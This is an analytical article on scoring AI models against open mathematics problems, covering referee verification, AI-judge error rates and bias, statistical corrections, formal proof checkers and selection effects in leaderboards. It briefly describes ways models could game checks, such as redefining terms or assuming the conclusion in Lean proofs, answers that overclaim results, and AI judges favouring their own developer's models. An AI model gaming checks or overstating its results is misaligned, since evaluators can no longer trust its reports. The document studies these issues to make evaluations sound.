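The referees disagreed less than this suggests. One called ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1 flawless and another wanted minor revisions, but both verdicts count as a pass. On problem 8, they debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's proof or ask for major revisions, which would fail it either way. The proof relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees spent a long time on this fact, thought it was probably true and agreed that proving it would take substantial work. On an open platform, an answer like this could easily wait years for review.

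The results depended as much on the rules for a pass as on the referees' judgment. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fail for poor citations. Three systems passed problem 2 with proofs that closely followed a published paper by the problem's contributor, in places reusing its labels without credit. Referees noted that copying of this kind would probably have led a journal to reject the work immediately.

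Complete verification takes a lot of specialist time. Thirty referees working for two days comes to about a day and a half per answer. At that rate, checking UQ's 87 open answers would take more than 130 days of work, not counting GPT-5's, and would require specialists in many more subjects. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

The third batch, in October 2026, separated the systems more clearly because they solved more problems. ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten new problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, which is built on an open-weight model, passed none. The comparison between ProofCouncil and Humanize, nine wins to none (p = 0.004), is the only one of the ten pairwise comparisons that remains significant after Holm's correction.

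This batch also changed how blank answers were scored. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a wrong answer could now score below zero for correctness, while a blank scored zero. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege declined five problems and passed three of the five it attempted. A ranking by problems passed gives Siege no credit for declining, although this left the referees with five fewer proofs to read. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed. First Proof therefore can't build a longer list of problems just by combining its batches.

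## Automatic checkers and the errors they make

First Proof had specialists referee every answer. That isn't practical for larger benchmarks, so they use software to screen answers or to judge them outright. Such a checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. When right answers are rare, most accepted answers can be wrong even if the checker accepts only a small share of the wrong ones.

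### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Nie and colleagues tested their validators on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because its answers are known and UQ's are not. The validator that UQ uses had 31% precision, 34% recall and 82% accuracy, which correspond to these counts:

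| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 22 | 49 | 71 |
| Rejected | 42 | 383 | 425 |
| Total | 64 | 432 | 496 |

The counts total 496, so four answers presumably had no usable verdict. Precision is 22/71 and recall is 22/64. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the validator accepted, is 49/432, or about 11%. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a validator that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time.

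The base rate is the share of all candidate answers that are right, in this case 64/496, or 13%. Writing *R* for recall, *F* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate,

precision = *Rb* / ( *Rb* + *F*(1 − *b*) )

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same formula for medical tests. The numerator is the share of answers that are right and accepted, and the denominator is the share that are accepted. The next table keeps the validator's *R* and *F* fixed and changes only the base rate.

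| Base rate | Right answers accepted, of 500 answers | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86 | 28 | 75% |
| 13% | 22 | 49 | 31% |
| 5% | 9 | 54 | 14% |
| 1% | 1.7 | 56 | 3% |
| 0.2% | 0.3 | 57 | 0.6% |

If 1% of answers were correct, a reviewer would read about 34 accepted answers for each correct one. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the validator could accept only about one in 290 wrong answers, but it accepted one in nine on the exam questions. Nobody knows the share of correct answers on UQ, but reviewers have verified only 11 of the eight original models' 4,000 answers.

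### What UQ's team tried

The 500 test answers came from five models, with 100 from each. Nie and colleagues tried 43 combinations of judging model and strategy. The simplest just asked a model whether the answer was correct. Others repeated the question, asked the judge to reconsider its verdict, took a majority vote or required a unanimous one. The most elaborate were pipelines of checks like the one UQ uses. A selection of the results:

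| Validator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, simple question | 13% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, pipeline | 20% | 16% |
| o3, simple question | 21% | 78% |
| o3, five unanimous verdicts | 26% | 14% |
| o3, pipeline with three runs of each check (used by UQ) | 31% | 34% |
| o3, pipeline with five runs of each check | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both pipelines must accept | 40% | 25% |

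Claude's simple verdicts were useless as a filter. Claude accepted 445 of the 500 answers, and 59 of those were right, the same share as among all 500. The pipelines did much better, but making them stricter didn't reliably help. Going from three runs of each check to five lowered both precision and recall.

The best precision was 40% (16 of 40 accepted answers were correct), with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 55%. Because this is the highest of 43 results, it is probably an overestimate (the winner's curse). If 1% of the answers it checked were correct, even this validator would have a precision of about 4%.

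Simple validators also favoured answers from their own or related models. Gemini overrated its own answers more than those of other models, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's. Claude overrated answers from all models. The o3 pipeline largely removed the bias towards the same or related models.

A biased validator could still rank models correctly if it overrated them all equally, so Nie and colleagues ranked the five answering models with six validators. Four of the five came first under at least one validator. The o3 pipeline reproduced the true order, which is encouraging, but this was one set of exam questions with a base rate of 13%. On unsolved questions, the true order would be unknown, so nobody could tell which of the six rankings to believe.

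### A correction that gives negative numbers

If a checker's error rates are known, it should be possible to work backwards from its pass rate to the true share of right answers. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978. A model with true solve rate *θ* has a pass rate of

*p* = *Rθ* + *F*(1 − *θ*)

because a share *R* of its right answers pass, along with a share *F* of its wrong ones. Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

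*θ* = ( *p* − *F* ) / ( *R* − *F* )

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The rapid test detected 94% of infections and gave a false positive for 3% of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

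Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate on UQ was 5%. With the error rates from Humanity's Last Exam, its estimated solve rate is

( 0.05 − 0.113 ) / ( 0.344 − 0.113 ) = −0.275

or minus 138 right answers out of 500. The estimate is negative for seven of the eight models, because their pass rates are all below 11.3%, which is what a model with no right answers at all should achieve. The exception is o3-pro, with an estimated 79 right answers. If that were true, about 36% of its passing answers should be right, but reviewers found only 9% of those they checked to be right.

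Chance error in the test can't explain Gemini's result, since the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 8.7% to 14.7%. Edwards and colleagues explain that impossible estimates may arise when error rates measured in one setting do not apply in another. The validator evidently rejects a larger share of wrong answers on UQ than on the exam, probably because exam questions have short answers, while many UQ questions call for long proofs, where o3 has more chances to find a fault. The validator's recall may also have changed.

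Some studies replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when estimating how often reviewers' comments are similar. That makes sense for an estimate slightly below zero, but on UQ it would give seven models a score of zero and hide the evidence that the error rates are wrong.

Measuring the false positive rate on UQ itself would be better, but little data is available. In the small experiment with 25 UQ questions, the validator accepted two of the 99 wrong answers, or 2%. With that rate and the old recall, Gemini would have about 46 right answers. That number would fall to 32 at a rate of 3% and 16 at 4%. The 99 answers are compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 7.1%, so we can learn almost nothing from the correction about how many questions Gemini solved.

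### Error rates that differ between models

Both of those wrongly accepted answers came from Gemini. Two answers prove little, but larger studies have confirmed that a judge's error rates can depend on which model's answers it is judging.

The Rogan-Gladen correction has become a common recommendation for AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines it with confidence intervals, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the estimate behaves in large samples. Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model would save a great deal of human labelling.

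*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting for an AI judge's errors moved the estimated gap between two models further from the truth. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With a second judge, the corrected results put Gemma 22 points behind.

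The judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For the first judge, recall minus the false positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Estimating the error rates separately for each model stopped the correction from giving a confidently wrong result, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, applied separately to each model, identified the better model but estimated its lead at about 15 points.

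Fiedler recommends publishing recall minus the false positive rate for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference between models, and weakening the claim if the interval excludes zero. UQ can't follow this advice yet, because estimating recall for a model requires a reasonable number of its correct answers, and no model on UQ has more than four verified ones.

Checkers' error rates may also rise as models improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared AI judges' verdicts on software patches with the results of running the projects' own tests. The judges were more likely to accept failed patches from more capable agents. Reusing the judges' error rates from an agent's previous version increased the error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. GPT-5's 88 passing answers on UQ could therefore reflect more convincing mistakes as well as more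 right answers.

More data from the judge would not necessarily help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that researchers can't tell from a judge's verdicts alone how strongly it favours answers with a particular feature, so the size of any correction comes from their assumptions. An exception is a preference for whichever of two answers comes first, which researchers can measure by swapping the order.

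### Four judges, seven models

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies on AI judges for the final verdicts. Seven models each made one attempt at 82 open problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics, with up to 12 hours per attempt and no internet access. Four of the models then judged all 574 answers, including their own. No expert has checked the verdicts. The table lists how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved.

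| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra leads under every judge, and all four judges agreed on eight of its solutions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent experiments, because the judges graded the same answers and may miss the same errors. Astra leads the runner-up by only two problems under GLM-5.3 and three under Qwen3.8-Max. Both leads are too small to be significant in a sign test, even if Astra had solved every problem the runner-up did.

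The ranking of the models below Astra depends on which model is the judge. As judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max each ranked itself second or joint second. Sol gave 22 of its 30 "solved" verdicts (73%) to the two OpenAI models, compared with 37% to 42% for the other judges. Sol may favour its own developer's models, or it may be better at finding errors in other developers' answers. Only expert verdicts on the answers could show which explanation is right.

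If a judge accepted 5% of wrong answers, a model that solved nothing would get credit for about four of the 82 problems. Every model except Astra gets credit for between two and six, averaged over the four judges. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between judges does not measure their error rates, and they propose having experts review a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample would include answers that every judge rejected, which are needed to estimate recall.

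### Credit for partial progress

Solve counts this low discard information about failed attempts. One problem in *OpenProblemBench* concerns a formula by the chemist Linus Pauling, applied to networks in which every point has the same number of links. It asks whether the formula's error vanishes as that number grows, regardless of the size of the network. Astra proved that it does, according to all four judges. Qwen3.8-Max proved it only for networks that are not too large relative to the number of links per point, and a solve count gives that partial result no more credit than a blank answer.

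The judges therefore also graded partial answers as trivial, nontrivial or breakthrough. A trivial result is an easy special case, a nontrivial one removes part of the difficulty, and a breakthrough overcomes a central obstacle. Adding nontrivial and breakthrough results to the solved problems gives much larger counts:

| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
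|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77 | 62 | 73 | 65 |
| Kimi K3 | 74 | 49 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 60 | 52 | 75 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 75 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 38 | 61 | 51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 48 | 58 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 20 | 22 | 33 | 18 |

These counts separate the models more than solve counts do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is last under every judge, at least 16 problems behind the next model, whereas by solve count it tied for last under two of the judges.

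But the counts also depend heavily on what each judge considers nontrivial. Astra loses first place to Qwen3.8-Max when GLM-5.3 is the judge. GLM-5.3-Flash comes second under one judge, fifth under another and sixth under the other two. It leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 18 problems when Sol is the judge, but trails Sol by 13 when Qwen3.8-Max is the judge. The 18-problem lead is significant by the sign test no matter how the two models' successes overlap. The test accounts for chance variation across problems but not for a judge's standards, so the larger counts can make an unreliable ranking look well supported.

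The judges also disagreed about honesty. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 25 of GLM-5.3-Flash's 82 answers claimed more than they had established, while GLM-5.3 judged that 76 did.

Partial grades help describe what models do with problems they can't finish, and they can support a claim that two models differ greatly if every judge confirms it. They are a poor way to rank models with similar solve counts, because changing the judge often reverses the order.

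### Testing an answer on related questions

A judge that reads an answer can be fooled by a confident style. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, test instead whether the answer helps a model with similar questions:

1. Take an unverified answer to a hard question, and find one or two related questions with known answers.
2. Give a model the hard question and the unverified answer as a worked example, and ask it to solve the related questions.
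3. Repeat this many times (they used 64 attempts) and record how often the model succeeds.
4. Do the same with the other candidate answers. The one that leads to the most successes is the most likely to be right.

The reasoning is that a correct solution contains a method that works on related problems, while a wrong one usually doesn't.

They tested the method on research-level mathematics questions with known answers. Each original question had nine AI-written answers, four right and five wrong, and one by the expert who had set it. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the method ranked a right answer first 76% of the time, compared with 67% when the same model simply graded the answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the method scored the right one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 71% for grading. It was especially good at lowering the rank of polished arguments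 that left out essential steps.

On easier competition questions, ordinary grading's top choice was right 94% of the time, against 86% for the new method. A model that can already solve the related questions does about as well with a bad example as with a good one. The related questions therefore have to be hard enough for a good example to help, but not so hard that the model fails even with one.

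Son and colleagues have not yet tested the method on open problems. In their experiment, about half the answers to each question were right, so every question had at least one right answer. On UQ, most questions probably have no right answer among the candidates, and for those questions the top-ranked answer would be wrong however well the method worked. A wrong answer that contains a useful idea could also score well. The method looks more promising for deciding which answers experts should read first than for counting solutions.

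### What formal proof fixes and what it leaves

Formal checkers accept almost no wrong proofs of the statement they are given, so their precision usually stays high even when right answers are rare. If *F* is zero, the formula for precision gives 100% at any base rate.

Automatic checking depends on preventing models from cheating. In *OEIS Open*, models can run commands on the computer where they write their proofs, so they could try to alter the conjecture, redefine a term to make it trivial or add the conclusion as an assumption. *OEIS Open* therefore compiles each proof on a clean system. The program SafeVerify then compares the proven statement with the benchmark's own copy, rejects changed definitions and allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

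SafeVerify accepted 147 of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions. A second checker, Comparator, rejected five of these because the Lean statements of the conjectures had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. These changes reduced the total to 144 and the score from 30% to 29%. A difference of three solutions hardly matters there, but on UQ it could move a model from first place to fourth.

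No checker can verify that the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. An AI agent wrote the statements in *OEIS Open*. People reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had solved and found no misstatements. By the rule of three, as many as 7% of solved conjectures could still be misstated, or about ten of the 147. *OEIS Open* says that some probably are, and that a misstated conjecture is probably easier to solve than the intended one.

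It also argues that such mistakes are unlikely to give one model a strong advantage over another. That is reasonable when models solve more than a hundred conjectures each. On FrontierMath Erdős, Astra led by two solutions, so a single misstated conjecture could have halved its lead. However, people can check a short list of solutions more carefully.

Formal checkers have high precision but lower recall. Translating a correct argument into Lean is hard, and many questions can't even be stated in Lean until someone builds the necessary definitions. *OEIS Open* also accepts only a proof or a disproof. A model would get no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, even though mathematicians might accept that result as the final answer for now.

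### Checkers written for one problem

Purpose-built programs avoid the translation into Lean, but someone has to write and test a new one for each problem. Some also need an AI judge. On HorizonMath, a model could match a reference value by writing out its digits instead of finding a formula. The benchmark uses a language model to reject such answers, which brings back some of the errors an automatic test was supposed to avoid.

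A purpose-built program can also miss correct answers. On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems because their programs would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One problem was to find a surface with many singularities, which are points where it isn't smooth. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by letting it pass through itself once. A month earlier, Epoch AI had changed the instructions for the surface problem because its program couldn't yet handle one of the methods they described. A model that used that method could have failed with a correct answer, while a model that used another would have received credit.

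## How the choice of questions, attempts and results tilts a ranking

A ranking can be unfair even if every solution was judged correctly. The benchmark's creators may have discarded the questions that one model could solve, or a developer may have published its model's successes but not its failures. These distortions, called selection effects, don't shrink as the list of questions gets longer, whereas the effects of luck do. When the leading models have only a few solutions each, adding or removing two or three can reorder the leaderboard.

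### Questions that one model has already failed

Nie and colleagues wanted hard questions for UQ, so they dropped those that GPT-4o seemed able to answer, then ranked GPT-4o on the rest. They report that this AI screening lowered o4-mini's estimate of the average chance that GPT-4o's answer was right from 51% to 14%.

Suppose models A and B can each solve 40 of 1,000 questions, including 20 that both can solve. If a team removes the 40 that A can solve and tests both models on the other 960, A solves none and B solves 20. The sign test then gives a p-value of about 0.000002 for a difference in ability, even though the models are equally able.

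Filtering hurts a model only to the extent that it has consistent strengths that its rivals lack. Suppose instead that both models can solve the same 80 questions, each with a 50% chance on any given attempt. A solves about 40, and the team removes them. On a fresh attempt at the remaining 40, each model solves about 20, so the filter doesn't put A at a disadvantage.

Experiments on ordinary tests have found that the choice of questions can bias a ranking. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered language tests against 18 models. Filtering with stronger models left harder questions, but the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on which model had been used as the filter. They also found that, on two datasets of questions people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score suffered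 most.

GPT-4o's zero on UQ is therefore weak evidence of how far it trails the others, although few people would expect a model of its age to do well. The later human review may have disadvantaged other models too. Reviewers saw attempts by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could treat obviously wrong answers as a sign that a question was hard. This would lower the scores of those three models and perhaps of o3-pro, a close relative of o3. The effect was probably small, because for many sites the team took the questions with the most votes. It would also have lowered Gemini's score, so it can't explain why Gemini came second.

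To measure the bias, the team could test every model on a random sample of the questions it discarded. If GPT-4o did better on these questions relative to its rivals, the filter had removed questions it would have solved. But experts would have to check the answers, so it is easier to prevent the bias by filtering with a model that will not appear in the ranking. Filters based on votes or age are safer still, because they don't depend on what any model can do.

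A list of open problems can introduce a similar filter unintentionally. FrontierMath Erdős includes only problems that were still open in August 2026, so it leaves out those that AI had already solved. Bloom estimates that only three to five of those were of the same calibre as the benchmark's problems (Adamczewski and Bloom, results page). Even so few could change the ranking, because GPT-6 Astra leads with only two solutions. If one earlier model had solved all of them, including them would give that model three to five solutions, though Astra might have solved some of them too.

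A model can also choose questions without attempting them. Gemini picked the conjectures in *OEIS Open* as non-trivial, interesting and suitable for automated proof. This doesn't exclude the questions Gemini can solve, and could even favour the kinds of problem it handles well. There is no obvious sign that it did, since Gemini 3.5 Flash came last of the three models tested on the full set.

### Failures that go unreported

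Suppose two equally good models each have a 1% chance per attempt of solving any given question in a set of 100. One attempts each question once and solves one on average. The other attempts each question ten times and solves between nine and ten on average. If the second model's developer publishes only the solutions, that model will look almost ten times as good as the first.

A developer can also try many problems and announce only the ones its model solved. As Willison pointed out, OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of ten solutions had no count of failures. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, repeated an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of about 2%. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the cost of finding the ten solutions but not of the failed searches. If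 the rumour is true and a failure cost as much as a success, the cost per solution including failures was about 50 times the published figure.

OpenAI disclosed more about its next release. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That number is needed to calculate the solve rates, which are about 9% for all results and 6% for full solutions.

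According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But OpenAI tried almost 11 problems for each one with a result. If the failures took as long as the successes, the work took about 32 hours per result and about 51 per full solution, including the failures.

These rates still can't be compared with another model's. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the gap is weak evidence about the model unless the two sets of problems were equally hard. The effort also varied between problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI says that one of the most important, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard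 procedure. A fair comparison would require another developer to run its model on all 4,000 problems with the same effort.

The number of results also fell soon after publication. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs. A ranking that compares one developer's new results with another's well-checked ones will favour the developer with the new results.

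### What remained of 700 attempts

Google DeepMind reported every stage of a similar search in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent attempted 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. An AI check removed most of the answers, and mathematicians then graded the rest.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
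| Answers that passed the AI check | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Answers to the question that Erdős had meant to ask | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 |

Fifty of the technically correct answers exploited loose or mistaken wording in the problem. Of the 13 meaningful answers, eight matched solutions already in the literature and five were new. The success rate was 1.9% for all 13 and 0.7% for the new solutions alone. A press release about five solved Erdős problems would have been accurate, but readers could not have worked out either rate from it.

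The wider public record of AI work on Erdős problems consists mostly of successes, because people seldom report failed attempts. Terence Tao and other mathematicians maintain a public list of AI contributions to these problems. A developer that tries every open problem several times will appear on such a list more often than one that has an equally good model but tries only a few problems once each.

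The results page for FrontierMath Erdős groups solutions by whether they came from the scored run, Epoch AI's other attempts, or anyone else. Of the 17 conjectures solved by 29 October 2026, Astra had solved two in the scored run and three more in the other attempts, and only outsiders had solved the remaining 12. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of the solutions. Adding these to an OpenAI model's score would credit it with work done under different limits, and the other developers' models had no comparable search.

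On 27 June 2026, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on the website of another of its benchmarks, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The problem pages still record solutions and notable partial progress, but a visitor who sees no solution from a model can no longer tell whether it failed on every problem or never tried any. Readers also need to know how many of the listed problems each model attempted.

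Repeating successful attempts can reveal some unreported failures. If a developer needed 50 attempts to get one proof, the same model will probably fail if it tries again a few times. GPT-6 Astra's proof of conjecture 126 passes this test, because Astra succeeded in all four of its attempts. But repetition can't reveal how many other problems a developer tried and gave up on. That requires a complete log of attempts, which is most convincing if the developer publishes the list of problems before starting.

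### Unequal budgets

A full log removes the bias only if the models also had similar resources. In *OEIS Open*, solve rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending per conjecture. When each model could spend $50, the first and third were eight points apart, so the third could probably have overtaken the first with ten times the budget. This estimate is based on spending within each run, and the models were told their spending limits, which may have affected how they worked.

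Developers and independent testers often get different scores for similar reasons. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible explanations for why its results on FrontierMath's exam-style problems differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, it may have used more computing power, or the difference may come from the problems, since OpenAI used a set of 180 and Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

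Developers can also have unequal access to the programs that check answers. Anyone may buy the programs for FrontierMath: Open Problems, but so far only OpenAI has. A developer with the programs can test thousands of candidate answers in private and announce the one that passes. That solution is still correct, but a rival without the programs has fewer chances to find one.

The remedy for all of these problems is a fixed protocol, in which one organisation runs every model with the same tools, budget and number of attempts. However, a fixed protocol may underrate a model that works best with different software, and it excludes results such as Astra's $405 disproof of conjecture 1. Separate lists for scored and unscored solutions, like those for FrontierMath Erdős, keep such results visible without mixing them into the ranking.

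### Private tests and missing competitors

Developers can also choose which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that some companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

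To see how much luck this could add, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 points and the other 1,052. A developer could have published the higher score and gained 17 points without changing the model.

They also found that the site gave companies very different amounts of data, which the companies could use to train models to win votes. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

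LMArena, which ran the site, disputed the findings. It argued that any company could submit more models, so it was not unfair for some to submit more than others. It also rejected the proposal to publish the scores of unreleased versions, saying the public could not use those models.

This reply is partly right, because a company that tests 27 versions may find one that really is better. But choosing the highest score also rewards luck (the winner's curse), which is unfair. On Chatbot Arena, new votes after a model's release can gradually correct a lucky score. A fixed list of unsolved questions offers no such correction, because the chosen version has already answered all of them.

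Testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result is particularly effective when solve counts are small. Suppose each version would solve two of 500 questions on average. One version has a 14% chance of solving at least four, o3-pro's count on UQ. The best of ten versions has a 79% chance, and the best of 27 has a 98% chance. These figures assume that the versions' successes are unrelated, but versions of one model tend to solve the same questions, so the real advantage would be smaller.

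UQ lets developers submit answers from new or updated models and requires the full prompt for each answer. The prompt shows how a developer obtained the answer, but not how many others the developer discarded. Organisers could fix this by requiring developers to register each version before testing it and to agree to the publication of every score. They could also test only versions that the public can use.

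Some developers don't enter at all, and a company that expects a poor result has good reason to stay away. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof's first batch, so the number of problems it tried was public. First Proof introduced stricter rules for the second batch, and Howlett reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to them. ProofCouncil's first place in that batch shows only that it passed more problems than the other three systems. The organiser can avoid this limitation for publicly available models by testing them without waiting for their developers to enter.

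### Testing models at different times

Models on a leaderboard are rarely tested on the same day, and events between tests can favor either the older or the newer model. Suppose two equally good models can each solve ten of 100 open problems, with six in common. Model A is tested first, and someone publishes its ten solutions. Model B is tested six months later.

| How the organiser compares them | A's solutions | B's solutions |
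|---|---|---|
| Both attempt all 100 before anyone publishes a solution | 10 | 10 |
| B attempts only the 90 problems that A left unsolved | 10 | 4 |
| The organiser scores both models on those 90 | 0 | 4 |
| B attempts all 100 after learning A's solutions in training | 10 | 14 |

Only the first comparison is fair. The second favours the older model, because it already has credit for six problems that B could also solve. The last two favour the newer model.

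UQ could run into the second problem, because Nie and colleagues say they may remove solved questions and replace them. If earlier models kept their credit for the ten questions that they have answered and reviewers have confirmed, a new model could never earn credit for those ten, although it could for the replacements. Experts have also had more time to check older models' answers. The organiser could correct for this by comparing how many solutions experts verified within a fixed period after each model's test, such as six months.

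The fourth row describes contamination, in which a model has seen the answers during training. UQ makes this likely for later models because its website publishes the candidate answers, and the team may also post verified ones on Stack Exchange. A future model could repeat o3-pro's answer without being able to work it out. To detect this, an organiser can compare a model's results on similar questions solved before and after its training cutoff. A model that does much better on those solved before the cutoff has probably seen the answers.

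FrontierMath Erdős has been free of contamination so far. As of 29 October 2026, every model that Epoch AI had tested had training data ending in June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the 68 conjectures. The papers in the models' offline library dated from 2022 or earlier.

Another check is to keep some problems secret from developers. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems in an older version of FrontierMath Tier 4, and Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 (18%) and ten of the 20 (50%). If the model had memorised answers, it should have done better on the 28. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test), so the secret problems may be easier, which would hide a small amount of memorisation. The check works best when the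 organiser chooses the secret problems at random.

### When removing solved questions is fair

Adamczewski and Bloom's remedy, cutoff filtering, leaves out conjectures solved before a new model's training data ends. This prevents the newer model from getting credit for solutions it has seen. But if the older model solved the excluded conjectures, it has no solutions left to count, as in the third row of the table.

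The bias could be substantial on FrontierMath Erdős, where removing the conjectures solved by the end of October would leave 51 and lower Astra's score from two to zero. Many of the 17 solutions came from OpenAI's October release, so this filter would remove many conjectures that suit OpenAI's models and might also lower the scores of later models with similar strengths.

Cutoff filtering is fair when no model in the comparison, nor a close relative of one, helped solve the removed problems. Two new models from companies other than OpenAI could reasonably be compared on the remaining 51. To compare Astra with a much newer model, Epoch AI would need a new list of unsolved problems and would have to run both models on it under the same limits before anyone publishes a solution. Developers often withdraw old models, so an organiser that wants to compare generations has to run the older models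 on each new list while they are still available.

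## How to report results when few questions are solved

UQ's leaderboard gives each model a numbered position but doesn't show how many answers people have checked or how uncertain the scores are. A single table can include all of this information. The one below covers the eight models in Nie and colleagues' published results and the two UQ has added since. It lists them alphabetically because any other order would look like a ranking.

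| Model | Questions attempted | Passed the validator | Checked by people | Verified solutions | Possible solutions | 95% interval for the true solve rate | Tier | Verdicts as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 500 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 4 | 0% to 2.0% | 1 | Sept 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 500 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 | 0% to 1.7% | 1 | Sept 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 500 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 1 to 7 | 0.01% to 2.9% | 1 | Sept 2025 |
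| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 500 | 25 | 10 | 3 | 3 to 18 | 0.12% to 5.6% | 1 | Sept 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 0.7% | 1 | Sept 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 500 | 88 | Not listed | 0 | 0 to 88 | 0% to 21.2% | 1 | June 2026 |
| K2-Think | 498 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 0.7% | 1 | June 2026 |
| o3 | 500 | 44 | 25 | 1 | 1 to 20 | 0.01% to 6.1% | 1 | Sept 2025 |
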